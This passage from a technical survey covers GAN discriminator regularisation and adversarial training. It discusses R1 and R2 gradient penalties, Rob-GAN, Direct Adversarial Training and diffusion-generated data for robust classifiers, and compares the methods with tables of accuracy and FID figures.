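Many recent systems have returned to R1 and R2 for stability. *Image Generation Models* (2026) argues that the generator's updates should stop once it has matched the data, and that the easiest way to achieve this is for the discriminator to be flat on real data. R1 pushes the discriminator's slope there towards 0, while the WGAN-GP penalty keeps pushing it towards 1.

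R3GAN, from *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025), combines both penalties with a loss that compares real and generated images in pairs. If $\Delta=D(x)-D(\hat x)$ is the difference between the scores of a real and a generated image, the discriminator minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1+e^{-\Delta})\big]+\frac\lambda2(R_1+R_2).$$

This loss is proven to converge locally, meaning that training settles if it starts close enough to the solution. It also made many of the usual stabilising tricks unnecessary, and R3GAN was competitive with the best models of similar size.

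For an adversary who may move both images of a pair, the same first-order expansion gives the two squared gradients, each multiplied by $1/(1+e^\Delta)^2$. This factor is 1/4 when the scores are equal and about 0.002 when $\Delta=3$. R3GAN omits this factor, so its discriminator has to stay flat even around pairs that it separates easily.

Several systems from 2026 use all or part of this recipe. *RelA-Diffusion* (2026) adds a paired loss with both penalties to a diffusion model that synthesises PET scans from MRI scans. *LiveBand* (2026), which generates musical accompaniment in real time, applies a penalty only at every eighth step, alternating between real and generated samples, and multiplies it by 8 to compensate. It also adapts the weight $\lambda$ during training, because a small weight makes the discriminator too strong and its gradients unstable, while a large one makes it too weak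 to guide the generator. Since $\gamma=1/(2\lambda)$, adapting $\lambda$ changes the strength of the implied adversary. The program by Bui and colleagues also adjusts $\gamma$, but with a different goal. However, *When Does Adversarial Refinement Help?* (2026) reports a negative result from adapting R3GAN to fill gaps in time series.

In *The Domain Is a Residue* (2026), a discriminator that judges small patches of an image overpowered the generator. Neither a lower learning rate nor spectral normalisation on every convolution prevented this, but an R1 penalty on real images did. A global limit on the discriminator's slope still allows the slope to reach that limit at the real data, while R1 flattens the discriminator there.

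Discriminators are now also used to speed up diffusion models, which normally need many steps to produce an image or a video. *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* (2025) turns such a model into a one-step generator and trains it against a discriminator built from the same pretrained network. Computing R1 exactly would require differentiating through a gradient of this very large network, so the method compares the discriminator's outputs on a real sample and on a copy with a little random noise. For noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected squared difference is about $\sigma^2\|\nabla D\|^2$, which is R1 up to a constant. A single noisy copy gives a rough estimate, with a standard deviation 1.4 times its mean, but the errors largely average out over many batches.

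Without this penalty, the discriminator's loss quickly fell to almost zero, and the generator produced only coloured plates. *SeedVR2* (2025) builds on the same method to restore damaged or low-resolution video in one step.

*AgentGarten* (2026) replaces the random-noise approximation with the exact R1 and R2 penalties for a discriminator made of a frozen network and a small trainable head. The frozen network has no weights to update, so the program only has to find how its features change when the input moves along the discriminator's gradient, and then differentiate the head's response to that change. The computation required for the exact penalties was one reason for using random noise, and this method avoids most of it whenever the large part of the discriminator stays fixed.

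The older penalty is also still in use. *CANMentor* (2026), a system that detects intrusions in vehicles' internal networks, trains its generator with WGAN-GP. In the high-frequency trading model described at the start of this section, no gradient can pass through the simulated exchange that matches buy and sell orders, so the program tries small random changes to the generator and keeps those that the critic scores highly. This search doesn't use the critic's gradient, but it can still favour changes that score highly only because of errors in the critic.

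## Training generator, discriminator and attacker together

A gradient penalty approximates the effect of an attack on the discriminator. Other methods run the attack itself during GAN training, usually a pointwise attack with the same limit for every image. The aim is a more robust discriminator and a generator that learns faster or produces better images.

### Rob-GAN

Liu and Hsieh (2018), in *Rob-GAN*, use the discriminator as an image classifier as well. One output branch separates real from generated images, and the other predicts the class, such as "cat". The design comes from AC-GAN, an earlier GAN whose generator receives a class label along with the noise and has to produce an image of that class. Each round of training goes as follows:

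1. Draw a batch of labelled real images and attack them with PGD, with a limit on the change in each pixel.
2. Generate a batch of images and leave them unaltered.
3. Update the discriminator to recognise the attacked images as real, to assign them to the right class, and to recognise the generated images as fake.
4. Update the generator so that its images pass as real and the classifier branch assigns them to the intended class.

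In AC-GAN, the discriminator learns to classify both real and generated images. Many generated images are too poor to show a recognisable class, so their gradients can mislead the discriminator. Rob-GAN splits the classification loss so that the discriminator learns classes only from real images and the generator learns them only from the images it generates.

After the joint training, a fine-tuning stage drops the real-or-fake task. The program attacks real and generated images alike and trains the classifier branch on

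$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[\ell(\theta;(x_{\rm adv},y))]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}[\ell(\theta;(x_{\rm adv},y))].$$

The code published by Liu and Hsieh recommends a weight $\lambda$ between 0.3 and 0.8.

The generated images are meant to reduce the gap between training and test data. When Liu and Hsieh trained a standard network adversarially on CIFAR-10, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input stayed small on training images but kept growing on test images. Adversarial training had flattened the loss only around the images it used, and a generator can supply any number of new images to train on.

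Liu and Hsieh add that at the equilibrium of the GAN game, the generated data match the true distribution, so the classifier could train on that distribution directly. However, their objective compares the generated images with the training set, so a generator that optimised it perfectly would just reproduce the training images. The classifier benefits only if the generator misses this optimum by producing plausible images that are not in the training set.

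The table shows the accuracy under PGD of the fine-tuned classifier and of a network with the same structure after ordinary adversarial training. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, so an attack size of 0.08 is about ten of the 255 brightness levels. The ImageNet subset has 143 classes, most of them dog breeds.

| Data | Attack size | Adversarial training | Rob-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 81.45% | 81.1% |
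| | 0.02 | 69.15% | 70.41% |
| | 0.04 | 53.74% | 57.43% |
| | 0.08 | 23.58% | 30.25% |
| ImageNet subset | 0 | 20.05% | 32.4% |
| | 0.01 | 18.3% | 25.2% |
| | 0.02 | 12.52% | 19.1% |
| | 0.03 | 8.32% | 13.7% |

On CIFAR-10, Rob-GAN's advantage appears only under attack and grows to 6.7 points. The paper's introduction reports a similar gain, from 29.6% to 36.4%, for a ResNet-18 under "a strong adversarial attack". On the ImageNet subset, the advantage is largest without an attack. Both classifiers keep about 42% of their original accuracy at the largest attack size, so Rob-GAN's classifier is more accurate on this subset but loses about the same share of its accuracy.

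The comparison tests the GAN components together. Rob-GAN's classifier trains on generated images, learns to detect fakes and goes through a separate fine-tuning stage, and any of these could explain part of the gain.

In *Improving Global Adversarial Robustness Generalization With Adversarially Trained GAN*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2021) train the generator to restore a clean image from an attacked one before the classifier sees it. Earlier defences of this kind often looked robust only because the generator kept the attacker from getting useful gradients. The PGD attack used in training therefore targets the generator and classifier together.

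### Does a flatter discriminator speed up the generator?

Liu and Hsieh also claim that the attack makes GAN training converge three to seven times faster. Their explanation starts from a generator with weights $w^t$ whose images the discriminator all rejects, and asks what it takes for the next weights $w^{t+1}$ to fool it completely. If $L_D$ and $L_G$ are the Lipschitz constants of the two networks, then

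$$1\approx D(G(z;w^{t+1}))-D(G(z;w^t))\le L_D L_G\,\|w^{t+1}-w^t\|.$$

The weights must therefore move by at least $1/(L_DL_G)$. Liu and Hsieh reason that when the discriminator is steep, the generator needs to move only slightly, "making the convergence very slow".

The inequality does not support this conclusion. It bounds how far the weights must move to fool the current discriminator, and a shorter distance normally takes less time. Suppose the generator follows the gradient of $D$ with a learning rate of 0.01, and $L_G=1$. Each update moves the weights by at most $0.01\,L_D$. With $L_D=1$, fooling the discriminator takes at least 100 updates. With $L_D=10$, a single update may be enough. If the discriminator is constant, $L_D$ is zero and the generator can never fool it, but the generator also learns nothing.

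The argument also assumes that the longer movement brings the generated images closer to real ones. This is plausible, because a steep discriminator can give a higher score for meaningless changes to a few pixels and then stop doing so after its next update, so the two networks may keep changing without progress. But this reason concerns the direction of the gradient, and the inequality concerns only its size. Rob-GAN also attacks only real images, so it only indirectly limits the slope at generated images, where the inequality applies.

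The experiments give better support. Liu and Hsieh trained four versions on the ImageNet subset, using the old and the new classification loss, each with and without the attack. With the new loss, the attack clearly made the inception score rise faster. The full method passed the final score of SN-GAN, a GAN with spectral normalisation, within 25 epochs at 64 × 64 pixels and after 50 at 128 × 128. The comparison with SN-GAN also reflects the added classifier branch, but comparing the four versions isolates the effect of the attack.

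These curves are plotted against epochs, and the attack adds computation to each epoch. An ordinary discriminator update processes one batch of real images and one of generated images. Five attack steps would add five more passes over the real batch, so the update would take about 3.5 times as much computation. This extra computation could cancel much of a threefold speed-up in practice.

### Penalising changes in the discriminator's output

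An attack can also supply a penalty instead of training data. Zhou and Krähenbühl (2019), in *Don't Let Your Discriminator Be Fooled*, train the discriminator on unaltered images but subtract $\lambda$ times

$$\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\max_{\|v\|\le\varepsilon}\big(D(G(z))-D(G(z)+v)\big)^2\Big]$$

from its objective, where $D$ is the score before any conversion to a probability. The attack takes a single step of fixed length along the gradient, and only generated images are involved. For small $\varepsilon$, the penalty is about $\varepsilon^2\|\nabla D\|^2$, so it is close to the R2 penalty.

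They prove that a discriminator that resists such attacks gives the generator a smooth objective. If moving every generated image by less than $\varepsilon$ changes the discriminator's average loss by less than some amount, the value of the game also changes by less than that amount. The discriminator may adapt to the moved images, but it could also stay unchanged, so adapting can only raise the value. Applying this argument in both directions gives the result. Husain's theorem gives a similar bound when the real data move.

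The penalty is enough to produce such a discriminator, at least at the optimum. In the original GAN, the discriminator's objective cannot exceed 0, and a discriminator that outputs a score of 0 everywhere has an objective of $-2\log2$ and no penalty. The best discriminator's penalty term is therefore at most $2\log2\approx1.39$, since otherwise it would do worse than the constant one. With $\lambda=100$, the root-mean-square change in its score under attack is at most 0.12. The proof does not cover the Wasserstein GAN, whose objective can exceed 0.

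In practice this penalty was often too weak, so Zhou and Krähenbühl also tried a stronger version. They write the score as $D(x)=w^\top\varphi(x)$, where $\varphi(x)$ holds the features in the network's last hidden layer, and penalise

$$\|\varphi(G(z))-\varphi(G(z)+v)\|^2+\alpha\|w\|^2.$$

Since $a^2 + b^2 \ge 2ab$, this quantity is at least $2\sqrt\alpha$ times the change in the score. It also penalises changes in the features that cancel in the output.

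The CIFAR-10 experiments compared the feature penalty with WGAN-GP's gradient penalty, random noise and no regularisation in 55 randomly chosen set-ups that differed in loss, architecture and learning rate. The feature penalty had the best FID in 37 set-ups and the gradient penalty in 11.

With the original GAN loss and the feature penalty, FID worsened as the attack got stronger, from 24.50 with the single gradient step to 27.43 with PGD and 30.35 with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which optimises each perturbation more thoroughly. The stronger attacks have more settings to tune, which may explain part of the difference, but one would still expect some improvement if finding the worst case were what mattered.

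### Direct Adversarial Training

Li, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *A New Perspective on Stabilizing GANs training*, attack both kinds of image and train the discriminator only on the results. They call the method Direct Adversarial Training:

1. Compute the discriminator's average output on a batch of real images and on a batch of generated ones.
2. Move each image one step in the direction that brings its output closer to the other batch's average. The length of the step is $\varepsilon$ times the length of the gradient, usually with $\varepsilon=1$.
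3. Update the discriminator on the moved images.
4. After several such updates, update the generator on unaltered images.

This method is closer to the inner loop of WRM than the other GAN methods described so far. It moves images further where the loss is steeper, while Robust GAN, which uses Wasserstein balls around real and generated data, moves every image by the same distance. If the loss were linear, a step with $\varepsilon=1$ would move images exactly as a WRM adversary with $\gamma=1/2$ does. To first order, the step also adds the penalty on the squared gradient of the loss derived in the previous section. The gradient includes the factor that R1 leaves out, so images that the discriminator already recognises with confidence barely move.

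The two methods differ on images that the discriminator misjudges. If a real image scores below the average for generated images, moving its score towards that average raises it. This makes the discriminator's task easier, and to first order the training rewards a steep gradient there. Li and colleagues see this as a way to escape from mistakes, but it may become a drawback late in training. If the real and generated scores had the same symmetric distribution, half the images would be on the wrong side of the other group's average, and the penalties and rewards would roughly cancel. R1 still flattens the discriminator at that stage.

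Li and colleagues added the method to three GANs on five data sets, and the FID on the training data improved in all 15 cases. SN-GAN's FID fell from 19.75 to 17.93 on CIFAR-10 and from 27.26 to 24.10 on photographs of bedrooms. InfoMax-GAN's FID on CIFAR-10 fell only from 17.71 to 17.69.

They also attacked the trained discriminators, which few GAN papers do. For a small GAN on MNIST, PGD needed an average of 3.2 steps to change the discriminator's classification of a generated image and 3.9 for a real one. With Direct Adversarial Training, it needed 37.4 steps for generated images and 7.4 for real ones. The generator had not yet converged, so the 37.4 figure may be weak evidence of robustness on convincing fakes.

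For SN-GAN on CIFAR-10, attacking only real images, as Rob-GAN does, reduced the FID only slightly, from 19.75 to 19.48. Attacking only generated images gave 19.64, and attacking both gave 17.93. Perturbing images during the generator's own update made training fail, with an FID of about 300. In that case, the generator follows gradients computed at images other than the ones it produced.

The best step size was about 0.6. Taking more steps improved the results at that size but worsened them at $\varepsilon=1$, so a stronger attack was again not always better.

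### What the attack adds to a gradient penalty

Random perturbations are too weak a control for these methods. Attacks and gradient penalties both use the gradient, so only comparing the two can show whether running the attack is worthwhile. The next table gives FIDs on CIFAR-10 for three GAN losses. The 2019 columns come from Zhou and Krähenbühl, and the 2020 columns come from Li and colleagues, who built on the earlier code but used different optimiser settings.

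| Regularisation | Original loss, 2019 | Least squares, 2019 | Wasserstein, 2019 | Original loss, 2020 | Least squares, 2020 | Wasserstein, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.25 | 32.03 | 41.58 | 30.20 | 25.20 | 29.43 |
| Gradient penalty (WGAN-GP) | 30.22 | 29.72 | 26.20 | 27.80 | 24.40 | 26.03 |
| Penalty on output changes | 24.06 | 27.42 | 28.42 | 29.37 | 26.49 | 27.26 |
| Penalty on feature changes | 24.50 | 25.22 | 24.90 | 27.89 | 26.05 | 26.83 |
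| Direct Adversarial Training | – | – | – | 26.98 | 24.38 | 25.67 |

In 2019, the feature penalty beat the gradient penalty with every loss. In the 2020 runs, the feature penalty and the output penalty were both slightly worse than the gradient penalty with every loss. Direct Adversarial Training came first in those runs, but it led the gradient penalty by only 0.82, 0.02 and 0.36 points. Each paper's own method scored best in its experiments, and the differences are small enough that tuning could account for them.

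Li and colleagues also tested a zero-centred gradient penalty, the kind their method approximates when the discriminator ranks images correctly. Its FIDs were 29.76, 28.67 and 43.06. These scores are surprisingly poor for a type of penalty that many current GANs use, and its weight was probably too high. A fair test would tune this weight for each loss.

The earlier evidence is slightly more favourable to the attack. In Terjék's experiments, searching for steep slopes improved the FID by about 2.5 points over a one-sided gradient penalty in the same code. Overall, the generator seems to benefit from a discriminator with moderate slopes, and an attack is one of several ways to get them.

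### Generated data without the joint game

The other half of Rob-GAN, training a robust classifier on generated images, has since become standard practice. Gowal and colleagues helped establish it in 2021, and Wang, Pang and colleagues developed the present recipe in 2023, which replaces the game between generator and discriminator with separate steps. Developers train a diffusion model on the ordinary training set, use it to generate millions of labelled images, and run adversarial training on the real and generated images together, usually with the TRADES loss.

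*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) compares results at several scales. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy with an attack budget of 8/255. WRN is WideResNet, a convolutional network, and the numbers after it are its depth and width. ViT is a vision transformer.

| Network | Generated images | Epochs | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
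| WRN-34-10 | None | 200 | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 400 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 800 | 91.43% | 63.96% |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 2,400 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |

The first million images bring the largest gain, about eight points, even though the network is slightly smaller. Later rows add longer training or larger networks, so the images do not account for all of the improvement. Accuracy on unaltered images also rises, whereas the methods that fine-tune or reweight against a distributional adversary usually reduced it.

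On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues used a budget of 4/255 and started from strong pretrained networks. Four million generated images raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.40% to 54.34% for a convolutional network and from 51.62% to 54.88% for a transformer.

They also use the internal features of the diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise. A simple classifier built on these features withstands very small attacks better than an ordinary network does. During adversarial training, an extra term pushes the classifier's features on an attacked image to resemble the diffusion model's features on the same image with a little noise added. The diffusion model stays frozen, and the finished classifier does not need it.

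Without generated images, this raised the WRN-34-10's accuracy under AutoAttack from 55.27% to 57.71%. With 50 million generated images, it raised the transformer's accuracy from 71.31% to 72.03%, above the best leaderboard figure quoted earlier. On ImageNet, the gains over using generated data alone were 2.08 and 0.65 points. In a control experiment, a network of the same design trained to classify noisy images replaced the diffusion model. Robust accuracy fell below that of the plain recipe, so exposure to noise does not explain the benefit.

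It is unclear why generated images help so much, since the diffusion model has seen only the training set. One explanation is image quality. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites scaling studies in which images with a lower FID made adversarial training more efficient. Huang and colleagues suspect that quality may not be the most important factor, because diffusion images are also easier to classify than real ones. Their measurements weakly support this suspicion, as a network trained with generated data needed 11 feature directions to keep 99% of its accuracy, compared with 14 for a network trained without it.

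More data cannot raise robust accuracy to 100%. The scaling studies predict a plateau near 90% on CIFAR-10. Some attacks within the permitted distance change the image so much that people misclassify it too, so the original label is arguably wrong.

### Robust discriminators as generators

A robust discriminator can also produce images without a generator. Attacks on a robust classifier tend to add recognisable features of the target class, whereas attacks on an ordinary one add what looks like noise. In the WRM experiment, for example, an attack turned an 8 into a plausible 3. If larger changes are allowed, an attack can turn an unrelated image into a new picture of the target class.

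*Learning Energy-Based Models With Adversarial Training* (Yin, Li and Rohde, 2022) trains a discriminator with an attacker that takes over the generator's role. The positive examples are unaltered real images. The negative examples start as images from other sources, which the attacker changes to raise the discriminator's score. Once the discriminator has learned to reject the crude results, the attacker can raise the score only by adding realistic features.

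In *Generative Robust Classification*, Yin (2022) used this idea to build a CIFAR-10 classifier with one such discriminator per class, using images from the other nine classes as negatives. The classifier assigns each image to the class whose discriminator scores it highest. The ten small networks together are about as large as the ResNet-50 used for comparison.

The new classifier was 88.12% accurate without an attack, compared with 90.83% for the adversarially trained ResNet-50. Under a Euclidean attack of size 0.5, it was 72.27% accurate, compared with 70.17% for the ResNet-50, and its lead widened under larger attacks. Images produced by attacking it had an FID of 50.38, which is better than the ResNet-50's 61.84 but far worse than a good GAN's. The robustness figures come from PGD attacks adapted to each type of classifier, so a stronger attack might change the ranking. The number of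 networks grows with the number of classes, which rules the method out for ImageNet.

A single network is enough in Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training*, which appeared in revised form as *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (2026). If $f_y(x)$ is a classifier's output for class $y$ before conversion to a probability, they define

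$$s(x)=\log\sum_y e^{f_y(x)},\qquad D(x)=\frac1{1+e^{-s(x)}}.$$

The relative sizes of the outputs determine the predicted class, and their overall level determines whether the image is classified as real. Training has two stages. The first is ordinary adversarial training of the classifier, which can be skipped by starting from an existing robust network. The second continues this training and adds the task of telling real images from fakes. Each fake starts as an unrelated photograph, which the program changes in $T$ gradient steps of fixed length to raise $s(x)$. After training, similar steps produce new images.

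The earlier 2022 method needed an R1 penalty to keep training stable. Yin and colleagues could leave it out because adversarial training of the classifier also kept the gradients on real data small, whereas ordinary classifier training made them explode. Here the attack has the same effect as a gradient penalty, even though it targets the class prediction and not the real-or-fake score.

The next table shows the effect of the second stage. Accuracy under attack means accuracy against AutoAttack with a Euclidean budget of 0.5 for the two CIFAR sets and 3 for ImageNet.

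| Data and network | $T$ | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 40 | 92.43% → 91.92% | 75.73% → 75.75% | 28.41 → 9.12 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | 45 | 72.16% → 65.76% | 47.78% → 45.94% | 23.59 → 10.73 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 15 | 64.91% → 61.31% | 39.96% → 39.96% | 15.12 → 6.87 |
| ImageNet, WRN-50-4 | 30 | 71.25% → 64.45% | 45.86% → 45.84% | 37.33 → 6.23 |

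The images improve greatly and the classifier keeps most of its robustness, but its accuracy on unaltered images drops by up to seven points. These results contradict Yin and colleagues' own claim that such hybrids "need not compromise on any dimension". More attack steps during training improve the images further but also reduce accuracy further. With $T=30$, the ResNet-50 reached an FID of 5.28, but its accuracy fell to 55.96% without an attack and 37.14% under attack.

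The best images came from a ConvNeXt, a more modern convolutional network, which reached an FID of 3.29 on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels. This is level with the dedicated image generator VAR-d16 (3.30), though a larger VAR model reaches 1.73. The ConvNeXt was 75.78% accurate without an attack and 56.40% under attack, compared with 33.38% under attack before the second stage. Most of that increase probably comes from the change of norm, because the original network had trained against attacks in the maximum norm.

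The discriminator learns where real images lie but not how common each kind is. According to Yin and colleagues' analysis, the ideal $D$ outputs 1/2 for every possible real image, whether typical or rare. The mix of generated images therefore depends on the starting images and the path of the attack, and the objective does not force that mix to match the data.

In *Your Classifier Can Do More*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) pursue the same combination by also aligning the scores of clean, attacked and generated images. They report state-of-the-art robustness with almost unchanged accuracy on the CIFAR sets and subsets of ImageNet.
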